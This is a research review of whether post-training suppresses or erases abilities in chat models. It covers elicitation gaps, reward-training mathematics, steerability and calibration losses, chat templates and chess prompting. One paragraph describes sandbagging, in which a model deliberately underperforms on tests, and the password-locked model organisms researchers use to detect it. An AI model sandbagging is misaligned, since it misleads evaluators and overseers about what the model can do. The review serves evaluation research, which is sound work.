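# Do evaluations of chat models miss abilities that post-training has hidden?

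## What does a capability score measure, and how can post-training hide an ability?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It produces essays, translations and computer programs by repeating this step many times. Companies, academic groups and government institutes test what these models can do, and the results inform research claims and decisions about whether a model is safe to release. The tests usually run on chat models, the versions that answer questions in conversation. Chat models are trained in two phases, and some abilities that the first phase produced look weaker or absent after the second. If such an ability is still in the model and an ordinary test fails to bring it out, the score understates what the model can do.

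### From base model to chat model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, or base checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts). A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

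Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model, which many papers call "instruction-tuned". It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example dialogues. Preference optimisation then raises the probability of answers that people, or other models, judged better than an alternative. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on these pairs of answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to the judgments and trains the chat model to score well on it. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

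*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage on selected data added 100 billion, and a stage on long documents added another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. For the larger model, everything up to the base checkpoint took about 47 days of computing, and post-training took about nine. The developers also included instruction data and worked reasoning traces in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. A current base model has therefore been trained on more than raw web text, which matters when an evaluator uses one to represent a model before post-training.

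### One task in two formats

The following lines are a prompt in completion format, the natural format for a base model:

```
bread → pain
milk → lait
apple →
```

The two finished pairs make the French word "pomme" the most likely continuation, even though nobody has asked for a translation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this way of using a model at length with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of that year. They call it in-context learning, which means that the model does a task from examples or information in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples (typically 10 to 100 in their tests), a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction.

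In chat format, the same request consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the words "Translate 'apple' into French", a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes from there. The model's chat template is the rule for placing these markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running open models, explains that even with these markers, a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models built from the same base model, but they use different markers, and the guide warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

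An evaluator can mix the formats by putting the two finished pairs in the user's turn, or by giving a chat model the bare lines above without the template. All of these prompts require the same knowledge of French, but post-training data are overwhelmingly in chat format.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. One is to bring out something the model already has, as with the French nouns. Base models needed examples for this, but a chat model can often do as well or better from an instruction alone. The other is to supply information the model could not have had. Someone who wants an email in their own style has to show the model some of their emails, and the model has to follow their style instead of its default. The paper uses the term "in-context steerability" for the ability to let information in the prompt override the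 model's default answer. A chat model could get better at drawing on what it already has and worse at using new information, and a school mathematics benchmark would show only the improvement.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. It answered 64.3% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained only an instruction, 68.0% with one example added, and 71.2% with several. The weights were identical in all three runs, so each figure is GPT-3's score with a particular kind of prompt.

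A capability score can be written as S(M, e), where M is the model and e is the elicitation procedure, meaning the prompts, sampling, tools or training that an evaluator uses to bring out the model's best performance. *CreditAudit* (2026), a paper on choosing between models, has a similar formula, in which the expected correctness of an answer depends on the system prompt, the required output format and the other instructions around the question. A leaderboard reports results for only one such setting.

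A model that solves a problem under a fair procedure has the ability to solve it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or need a different procedure to show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) reflects this difference in its definitions. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across inputs typical of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, if the task is translating single French words, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who does not know a prompt that works. Since nobody can try every prompt, it is very hard to show that a model does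 not possess a capability.

A score is a lower bound on ability unless something has inflated it. Blind guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options, and the test questions may have appeared in the model's training data. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best result on the same questions, that result is partly luck, so the evaluator needs to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the final score on another.

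The distance between the usual test and the best available one is the elicitation gap. For a stated budget B, which limits the evaluator's effort, computing and data,

**G(B) = max S(M, e) − S(M, e₀)**, with the maximum taken over all procedures e within B,

where e₀ is the default test. If a model scores 40% by default and the best procedure within the budget would bring it to 55%, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap cannot be negative so long as the default test is itself within the budget, and it cannot shrink as the budget grows. In practice evaluators know only the procedures they have tried, so, sampling error aside, their estimates of the gap are lower bounds too. Stating B is essential. With enough data and computing an evaluator could train almost any skill into a model, and an unlimited budget would turn the gap into a measure of what the model could be taught.

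*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, already uses the term for an idea shared by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two organisations that evaluate advanced models, Apollo Research and METR. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation techniques help about as much as five to twenty times more training compute.

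Much of that benefit has nothing to do with post-training. A model does better at arithmetic with a Python interpreter than without one, but that doesn't mean its developers hid its arithmetic ability. A large elicitation gap shows that the default test was weak. To show that post-training hid an ability, one also needs evidence that the model had the ability before post-training and could use it then without the help it needs now.

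### Lacking an ability, leaving it unused, refusing to use it

Suppose a chat model scores zero on a test that asks for working code to exploit a known software flaw. The score alone does not show why. The model may lack the ability, in which case no reasonable prompt will produce the code. It may have the ability but not use it by default. For example, post-training may have favoured brief answers, so the model writes a sketch when the test needs a complete program. Or it may refuse because its developers trained it to turn down requests that look dangerous.

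Refusals are the easiest of these to spot because they are usually explicit in the output. An evaluator can count them separately, or ask the developer for a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. An ability that the model has but doesn't use is harder to detect, because the output looks like a genuine attempt that failed. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) try to separate "can't" from "won't". When a model does not answer from a viewpoint it has been told to adopt, they ask it which of two answers fits that viewpoint. They classify the failure as "won't" if the model picks correctly and "can't" if it cannot. A "can't" result applies only to the prompts used, and further training may undo the inability.

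Greenblatt and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a model might deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In natural examples, researchers have no known answer to check their results against, so Greenblatt's team and others use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property. Here that property is a hidden ability, and researchers can check whether an elicitation method finds it.

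### What training may do to an ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, describe three ways fine-tuning might affect an ability learned in pretraining. It might delete the ability, leave it intact but strengthen a competing one, or add a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper, so that the old computation still runs and only its output changes.

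Jain and colleagues built a small network that counts how often one letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number, q, so the network could get every example right by counting the old letter as before and adding q at the end. From its answers, the network appears to have stopped counting the old letter, but internally that is still the only letter it counts. In their artificial settings, Jain and colleagues typically found a wrapper of this kind and rarely any real change to the underlying ability. Consistent with this, they define a model as having a capability if a simple linear readout from some layer of the network gives the right output, whatever the model finally writes.

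Letter-counting networks are very different from chat models. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for a similar split between inner state and answer in six open base models and their post-trained versions. The models had to say whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to the network's internal activity) separated the two kinds of text well in both base and post-trained models. The models' own answers separated them poorly, and post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by an average of 0.34 on a standard scale. It looks as if the information survives post-training but the models make less use of it when they answer.

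The base models answered badly too, so post-training did not hide a skill they had previously shown. Classifiers that used only short word sequences also separated the texts, so a probe can succeed even when the model lacks the ability. On a second task, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training instead corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. In the two models whose training Laubrock could follow stage by stage, the change was in the early layers rather than at the output. Laubrock considers the findings largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but only for what a model represents. That hypothesis holds that models gain their knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style.

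Whatever the mechanism, an evaluator needs to classify abilities by how the model behaves and how much effort it takes to restore them. An ability is *suppressed* if it is absent under the default test but returns with little effort, and *erased* if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. These are the ends of a scale, and an ability that takes half as much effort to restore as to teach afresh lies between them.

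### How reward training lowers a probability without removing it

The mathematics of reward training gives a reason to expect suppression. In the standard set-up the developer maximises the average reward of the model's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the notation of Dierking and colleagues, who use the formula in a study of one-sided post-training, the objective is

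average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base model),

and a larger β means a weaker penalty. For any prompt x and answer y, the best solution is

**new probability(y | x) = base probability(y | x) × exp(β × reward(x, y)) ÷ Z(x)**,

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. At the optimum, no transfer of probability from one answer to another can improve the objective, and setting the derivatives accordingly gives log(new) = log(base) + β × reward + a constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the steps, with β defined the other way up, so that the exponent there is reward divided by β. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers on language models largely rediscovered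 it.

In a hypothetical case, the base model gives a blunt answer to some prompt with probability 20%. The test counts that answer as correct, but the reward model gives it a lower score because of its tone. All other answers earn the same, higher reward, and the difference multiplied by β is 5. The odds of the blunt answer start at 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by exp(−5), about 0.0067, which reduces them to about 0.0017, a probability of about 0.17%. An evaluator sampling one answer at a time would need five samples on average to see the blunt answer before post-training and nearly 600 afterward.

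How bad this looks depends on how the test is scored. A test that takes only the single most probable answer gives no credit for the blunt answer. A common alternative is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For problems like this one, pass@100 would be about 15% and pass@1000 about 81%. A new prompt or further training would fully restore the odds if it multiplied them by 148.

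Because the formula only multiplies, it cannot reduce a positive probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a formal proof that if the base model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. The formula also leaves the relative odds of any two answers with equal reward unchanged. In this sense, reward training reweights the base model's distribution rather than replacing it. But the remaining probability can be too small to detect. If the reward difference times β had been 20 instead of 5, the blunt answer would appear about once in two billion samples, which no evaluator could distinguish from absence by sampling.

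The formula also rests on assumptions that real training does not meet. It treats each prompt separately and assumes the model can assign any probabilities to the answers, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one affects others. It describes the end point of perfect optimisation. It also needs the KL penalty, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty merely opposes the pull towards a few high-reward answers and that developers must tune it carefully. Basic SFT has no such penalty. Its ideal solution puts probability one on the example answer and zero on everything else, for every prompt in the training data. Where SFT comes first, reward training may start from a distribution that SFT has already narrowed. The formula makes suppression plausible but does not show that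 it happens in any particular chat model.

The objective averages over the prompts used in training, which are mostly in chat format. It doesn't constrain behaviour on other prompts, where the effect of training depends on how far the changes to the shared weights carry over. Training may therefore affect a model's response to a bare list of word pairs less than its response to a polite request for the same translation, or it may affect both equally.

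### Three signs of suppression

If an ability is suppressed rather than erased, it should be detectable in at least one of three ways. First, the chat model may do better when the prompt format changes, for instance when the chat template is removed or worked examples are added. This is the most direct sign because the weights have not changed, but it only counts as evidence if the prompt doesn't give away part of the answer, as the French–English dictionary would.

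The base checkpoint may do better than the chat model. A good result from the base checkpoint shows that the ability existed before post-training, but it cannot show that the chat model still has it, because the two models have different weights. A poor result may only mean that the base model needed examples to identify the task.

Finally, the ability may return after light fine-tuning, which means further training with few examples, few steps or few changed parameters. But a model that improves after 500 examples may have learned a new skill rather than recovered an old one. The natural control is to give the same examples to a comparable model that never had the skill. Researchers have also proposed measuring the difference directly, with a quantity called excess description length. To compare models, an evaluator can avoid part of the problem by giving them all the same task-relevant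 training before scoring them, a practice known as train-before-test.

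## Which in-context abilities weaken after post-training?

Sorensen and colleagues compared three base models with the developers' own chat versions of them: Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. On a small set of general benchmarks, where examples only call up existing knowledge, the chat models mostly matched or beat the base models. On a much larger set of tasks that test in-context steerability, the chat models often did worse.

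### Predicting one person's answers

The steerability tasks come from Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks drawn from over 40 data sources. In many of them, the model must predict what one person will say. In a task built from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the prompt describes the task, lists up to 21 questions with one respondent's answers, and ends with a new question. General knowledge helps only a little, because the model has to infer this person's views from the earlier answers. In other tasks, the model sees a few draws from an unknown random process, or a few texts of one kind, and is scored on how well it predicts the next one.

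Sorensen and colleagues gave the base models every task in one plain-text template, with the labels "Description", "Input" and "Output" on separate lines. They tested the chat models with that same template and two versions in chat format, and reported whichever did best. This favours the chat models, since the best of three results includes some luck and the base models were tested with only one template. Because the plain-text template was among the three, the results also show that going back to plain text did not remove the weakness, although many other templates were not tried.

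The models were scored on accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of answers the model predicts correctly. Loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person chose. The table counts statistical comparisons, each between one chat model and its base model on one task.

| Test | Chat model worse | No significant difference | Chat model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability tasks with fixed answer options, accuracy | 35 | 33 | 7 |
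| Steerability tasks with fixed answer options, loss | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Steerability tasks with free-text answers, loss | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General benchmarks, accuracy | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Two of the seven accuracy gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person prefers, a task close to what preference optimisation trains a model to do.

The published counts do not quite add up. The paper reports 76 accuracy comparisons on the steerability tasks, but its breakdown of 35, 33 and 7 totals 75. The 76 is probably a slip, since three model pairs on 25 tasks would also give 75, as do the loss comparisons. For the general benchmarks, three pairs on eight datasets make 24 comparisons, but the paper accounts for only 23, and one missing result could not change the pattern.

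Sorensen and colleagues print exact scores, which show how large the differences are, for five multiple-choice tasks that they held out to test their own training method. The differences in accuracy on these tasks are small. On the World Values Survey task, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma, from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. Across all fifteen comparisons, the chat model scored lower in nine and higher in six, and the average difference is close to zero. The drop in steerability is therefore widespread in the full collection, but at least on these tasks it is modest in accuracy.

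### Why loss can worsen while accuracy holds

On the same five tasks, the loss of the Gemma and Qwen chat models was roughly two to four times that of their base models. The two results are compatible because loss and accuracy measure different things. For each answer, the loss is

**loss = −log P(true answer | description, earlier examples)**,

whereas accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first.

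Suppose that 60% of the people in a survey answer "yes" to a question, and that nothing in the prompt helps to tell who they are. One model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. Both predict "yes" every time, so both are right 60% of the time. But the average loss is 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second, because every "no" adds 4.6 to the second model's total.

Gemma's results follow this pattern closely on the number game, in which the model predicts whether a person will judge that a number belongs with a given set of others. The chat model was about as accurate as the base model (65.6% versus 64.3%), but its loss was much higher (1.80 versus 0.71).

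The underlying problem is calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Sorensen and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the World Values Survey task, the gap was 1.5 percentage points for Gemma's base model and 22.3 for its chat model, and 2.0 and 19.1 for Qwen's. The Gemma and Qwen chat models were worse calibrated than their base models on all five tasks. Llama's chat model was better calibrated on four of the five, so overconfidence seems to depend on how the developer does post-training.

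Poor calibration alone does not show that a model has stopped learning from the examples. Raising the sampling temperature, which divides all the log-probabilities by a constant greater than one, would make the confident model in the survey example more cautious without changing its ranking of the answers. Much of the extra loss could come from such overconfidence. But overconfidence cannot explain a fall in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the top-ranked answer. The 35 significant falls in accuracy are therefore better evidence of weaker steerability than the more dramatic loss figures.

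Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes but don't test them directly. Post-training may give the model such strong default answers that examples rarely override them, it may focus too heavily on tasks with one right answer, or it may fit the model to particular benchmarks. One of their side experiments gives the second idea little support. Base models trained on 3,900 sequences from tasks with a single right answer were about as steerable as those trained on 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite. However, commercial post-training uses far more data than this.

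### Fewer different answers

The gap between base and chat models is much wider on requests that have many good answers. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 such tasks with answers that a program can check, sampled 100 answers per task, and counted the distinct valid ones. Given only a description of the task, base models produced 5.8 on average and chat models 11.7. Most of the base models' answers were invalid because the models had not identified the task. When the prompt also contained three examples, the base models produced 44.2 and the chat models 20.7. The chat models' answers were still mostly valid, but they repeated themselves.

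When a chat model's samples are nearly identical, each extra sample adds less to its pass@k score. A single-answer test would show the same model at its best.

Chat models were also worse than base models at matching a known distribution of answers, such as the distribution of opinions in a population. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for chat models across seven datasets and three model families. According to the paper's text, chat models did worse on every task, but its results include one exception in 21 comparisons, Llama's predictions of random draws from an urn.

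Training a base model further does not always cause these weaknesses. Sorensen and colleagues developed a method called Spectrum Tuning, which fine-tunes a base model on descriptions followed by many examples in random order and applies the training loss only to the answers. On the five held-out multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and equal loss in the other. Their accuracy was the same in ten comparisons, higher in three and lower in two. On general benchmarks, they scored about as well as the base models and below the ordinary chat models.

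The method also worked when it started from the chat models' weights, bringing loss, variety and the match to known distributions back to nearly the levels it reached from base models. The chat models may still have had the ability, but the training may have taught the skill as much as restored it, because it used 38,800 sequences of exactly this kind of task and also improved base models.

### Training a model toward one point of view

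Developers change many things at once when they turn a base model into a chat model, so comparing released base and chat models cannot show which part of the training weakens steerability. Dierking and colleagues isolated one candidate, a training signal that always favours the same point of view.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that represent opposite ends, or poles, of a cultural value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects attitudes to uncertainty. The set covers six values, including individualism and respect for hierarchy. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward each pole of each value, making twelve runs per model. They call the starting model "base", although GPT-4.1 mini, at least, was already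 a chat model. The experiments therefore test how one-sided training affects steerability and do not reproduce the step from base model to chat model.

To measure steerability, the researchers described one pole as a principle and emphatically told the model to answer by it, even if it would otherwise choose differently. They then repeated the question with the opposite principle. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction both times. Llama's steerability on held-out questions fell from 88% to 27% after 48 training steps, and to 0.9% after three passes through the training data. By then the models chose the action they had been trained toward almost every time, whichever principle the prompt contained. The result was about the same for questions on work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

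That figure comes from SFT. After DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the model nearly always chose the trained pole on neutral questions under every setting tested, but its steerability varied with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and dropped below 25% with the weakest. A one-sided default is therefore poor evidence that a model can no longer take the other side. The RLHF runs on Llama gave results in the same direction as the rest, but the measurements are less reliable because the test compares the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, and after RLHF the models on average put less than half of their probability on those two letters.

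Steerability declined less in written answers than in multiple choice. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options, asked Llama to argue in its own words, and had another language model rate the position on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the requested pole. When Llama was instructed to take the pole opposed to training, the average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 at the end. The same models had lost nearly all steerability on multiple-choice questions about the same situations, but judging by the average, most of their written answers still leaned toward the requested pole. An evaluator who used only multiple choice would have concluded that the ability was gone.

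### "Can't", "won't" or a habit

The researchers used their recognition test to check whether the model can't do something or just won't. In this test, the model only has to pick the action that fits the stated principle, and the researchers told it that its own preference didn't matter. As with steering, a question counts only if the model gets it right for both poles.

Recognition fell along with steerability, from 76% to 11% in Llama, so by this test most of the failures were cases of "can't". Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the fully trained Llama models on correctly answered recognition questions for both poles, using no prompts that asked the model to follow a principle. Within a few updates, recognition and steerability on held-out questions rose from near zero to over 90%. In ordinary use, the models still chose the pole from the original training on 90% of questions.

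The results were less clear when the researchers repeated the experiment with questions from Pew Research Center surveys, training models toward the majority view of one demographic group rather than another's.

| Held-out questions | Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Cultural values | Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
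| US politics | Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| US politics | Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| US religion | Recognition | 14% | 19% | 78% |
| US religion | Steerability | 42% | 32% | 78% |

If an ability returns after a few updates, it is misleading to say that the model "can't" do the task. The recognition score is another reason to doubt that the ability is gone. Random guessing would get both poles right about 25% of the time, but the trained models did so only 11% of the time. To score below chance, a model has to choose the same action repeatedly under opposite descriptions. We would expect this if the model had learned to pick the trained action whenever the two actions appeared together, whatever the question. Such a habit would cause a recognition failure even if the model still represented the difference between the poles, and it would explain why written answers held up so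 much better. Jain and colleagues' letter-counting network, in which the old computation continued under a new output, is a simple example of how this could happen.

The result may reflect new learning as well as recovery. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may transfer to the other. The recognition training was not especially light either, because although improvement came early, the full runs had twice as many updates as the one-sided training before them. On the Pew questions, recognition of the political positions rose from 13% before any of this training to 64% after it, and recovery cannot explain a rise above the starting level. The recognition questions taught the models something there, and they may have done so on the cultural questions too.

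The cultural-values result looks more like suppression than erasure, mainly because the written answers needed no further training. But the result comes from a deliberately extreme training signal, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. They did not set out to describe deployed chat models, whose training combines many aims.

### What further training costs a chat model

Companies often take a finished chat model and train it again on material from their own field. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured the side effects in seven chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. They trained the models on mixtures of general and legal data, or general and medical data, using SFT, DPO or both. Then they tested each one on 28 established benchmarks, some of them adapted, in three groups:

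- CAN covers what the model could do if prompted ideally, such as knowledge, reasoning, use of a passage in the prompt, and robustness to rephrasing or a change of language.
- WILL covers what it does by default, such as how much it writes and when it refuses.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, for example by producing a required format, calling tools correctly or keeping to a commitment made earlier in a conversation.

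The largest model, Qwen3-Next with 80 billion parameters, shows why a single benchmark can mislead. After training on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 0.7% on a standard test of instruction following. But its multilingual robustness, measured with school mathematics in ten languages and reading questions in six, fell by 16.4%. These are all relative changes, so a 16.4% fall would take a score of 70 to about 58.5.

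SFT weakened in-context abilities more than DPO did. With matched amounts of data and the same learning rate, average scores fell by 12.7% after SFT and by 2.7% after DPO. In the Llama models, SFT on legal data cut multilingual robustness by as much as 29.4% and answer length by 35.8%. It also lowered their instruction following by 13.5%, but the loss was only 1.7% when DPO followed SFT. This recovery suggests that SFT probably had not erased the ability, though the DPO stage used 126,000 preference pairs and could have taught the models a good deal. The legal subject matter does not seem to be the cause of the losses. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with a general-purpose instruction set, some abilities declined less and others more.

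*CapTrack* shows that a further round of post-training can weaken some of a chat model's abilities while barely changing its scores on well-known benchmarks. It cannot detect abilities that the original post-training had hidden, because every model in the study was already a chat model when the reference scores were measured.

The CAN tests also probably don't use ideal prompts. An ideal prompt is the one that works best for a given model, and finding it requires a search. Thede and colleagues evaluated all versions of a model under one fixed configuration, took the most probable token at each step, and deliberately avoided tuning the inference settings to particular models or benchmarks. This is a sensible way to compare models under equal conditions, but it doesn't search for the best prompt. One CAN test does reword questions, but only to measure how well the model handles the new wording.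 In effect, the CAN tests compare two models under one default procedure, e₀, so a lower score may mean that the ability has weakened or that the prompt no longer works as well for the model.

After SFT, the study's Llama models wrote much shorter answers and used 13.6% fewer steps on the reasoning benchmarks. A model that writes out less of its working may make more mistakes in mathematics even if it could still solve the problems when asked to show every step. Some of the results listed under CAN might therefore belong under WILL. The same doubt applies to the multilingual result, which can't be treated as a lost ability until someone has tried other prompts.

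### Which abilities are at risk

Post-training is least likely to weaken a model's ability to do tasks that have one right answer and that it can do from an instruction alone. These include most of what standard benchmarks test, such as general knowledge and, in many chat models, mathematics and code. Further SFT can still damage mathematics and code. Thede and colleagues found that losses in these two areas accounted for most of an 11.3% fall in knowledge and skills in the Gemma models, while the Qwen models stayed stable.

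Some abilities that use information from the prompt hold up well after post-training. In the same study, answering questions about a supplied passage declined only slightly in every model and setting, and work with very long documents was largely stable. These tasks require the model to find an answer in the text, and that answer often doesn't conflict with what the model would say by default. Problems arise when the prompt does conflict with the model's default answer. Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuned models on instructions and tested them on passages that contradicted facts they had memorised. The models' reliance on the passages first rose during fine-tuning and later fell.

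Steerability toward an unfamiliar person or an opposing view is at moderate risk. Released chat models commonly lose some accuracy, but the losses are often small, and the near-total loss in the one-sided experiments came from training that no developer would use for a general assistant. Variety and calibrated uncertainty are at greater risk, at least in the Gemma and Qwen models, which differed greatly and consistently from their base models. An evaluator should expect a chat model to do worst, relative to its base model, at simulating a range of people, generating many different candidate solutions, or stating how likely each of several outcomes is.

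## How much can a different prompt bring back?

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to check whether a weakened ability is still present in a chat model, because it doesn't require changing the weights. An evaluator can change the format around the question, add worked examples, write the first words of the answer, tell the model explicitly how to behave, or ask the same question many times.

### Removing the chat template

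The smallest change to the prompt is to keep the request but remove the markers that format it as a chat. If an ability returns, the markers were suppressing it.

Most of the evidence concerns variety, one of the abilities that post-training weakens most. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models mostly produced versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver, when given the request "Write a metaphor about time" in a chat template. Without the template, they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. *The Price of Format* (2025) also reports that chat templates sharply reduce the range of topics and meanings in the output of instruction-tuned models, though all its measures of variety are automatic.

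More variety isn't always an improvement, because a model that has misunderstood the task also produces varied text. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares stories written from a completion prompt, which ends with "The story is as follows:", with stories written from a chat prompt, which contains the instruction "Write a story". Both prompts include the same opening lines. Instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than base models on every measure, and the chat template usually reduced variety further. But the base models often produced repetitive text or something that wasn't a story, and a measure of quality rose after instruction tuning.

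Removing the template seems to bring back only part of the lost variety. Similarly, plain text did not restore steerability in Sorensen and colleagues' tests.

### Chess in game notation and in chat

Chess is the best-known case in which the format of the prompt seemed to change how well a model did on a task with clear right and wrong moves. The case mostly involves OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024.

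People publish chess games as lists of moves in Portable Game Notation (PGN). Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4's pretraining data included games in this notation, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. A completion prompt for chess is the start of such a record, which the model continues with a move:

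```
[White "Carlsen, Magnus"]
[Black "Nepomniachtchi, Ian"]
[WhiteElo "2885"]
[BlackElo "2812"]

1. e4 e5 2.
```

In September 2023 people discovered that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a new OpenAI model that continues text and has no chat format, played chess well when prompted like this. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) tested it and three other OpenAI models in 878 games against a program that moved at random and Stockfish, a very strong chess program set to roughly amateur level. The chat models tended to respond to the bare game record with explanations, so Acher told them in a system message (text that sets up a conversation before the user's first turn) that they were grandmasters, and then sent each move as a separate message.

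| Model | Format | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | Not estimated |

Elo is the standard rating scale for chess players. The 391-point gap between the first two models means the stronger one should take about 90% of the points in games between them. The completion model's advantage in legal play was also larger than the table shows. In 53 of its 70 "illegal" games, it had written all or part of "1-0", the notation for a win by White. It was nearly always playing Black in those games, and usually in a lost position, so this was close to resigning.

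Acher concluded that training for chat makes a model worse at chess. The games alone cannot establish this, because the models differ in much more than format and, as Acher acknowledges, nobody outside OpenAI knows how their chess data compare. Completion format is also not enough for good play, since the fourth model, text-davinci-003, was an older completion model and made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games.

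*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a cleaner comparison because it tests one chat model with different prompts. The experimenters gave gpt-3.5-turbo positions from the middle of real games and asked for the next move. Among prompts that nearly always produced an answer in the form of a chess move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. The model did better when one message contained the whole game than when the moves alternated between user and assistant. Acher's chat prompt resembled the alternating format, so his results probably understate what the chat models could do.

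With the best chat prompts, much of the remaining gap between the chat model and the completion model was in following the rules. The chat model still made far more illegal moves than the completion model, whose rate was 0.25% or lower. When the chat model's moves were legal, the experimenters could not confidently distinguish their quality from the completion model's.

The moves a prompt lists before a chess position can also affect how well a model plays from it. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on chess puzzles preceded either by the moves of the real game or by an absurd but legal sequence that led to the same position. The model solved half as many puzzles after the absurd sequence. Carlini suggests that strange moves may lead the model to predict the play of weaker players or to lose track of the board. A low score after the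 absurd sequence would be a poor measure of how well the model can play.

### Worked examples

Worked examples show the model what kind of answer the evaluator wants. If a few of them greatly improve its performance on a difficult task such as chess, the model almost certainly had the skill already, because so few examples could not have taught it.

According to Willison, the blogger Dynomight used examples to bring GPT-4o, a later chat model, almost up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two changes that helped most were including three examples, each with a game so far and a valid next move, and having the model repeat all the previous moves before adding its own. Repeating the moves puts an unbroken game record directly before the new move, much as in a completion prompt.

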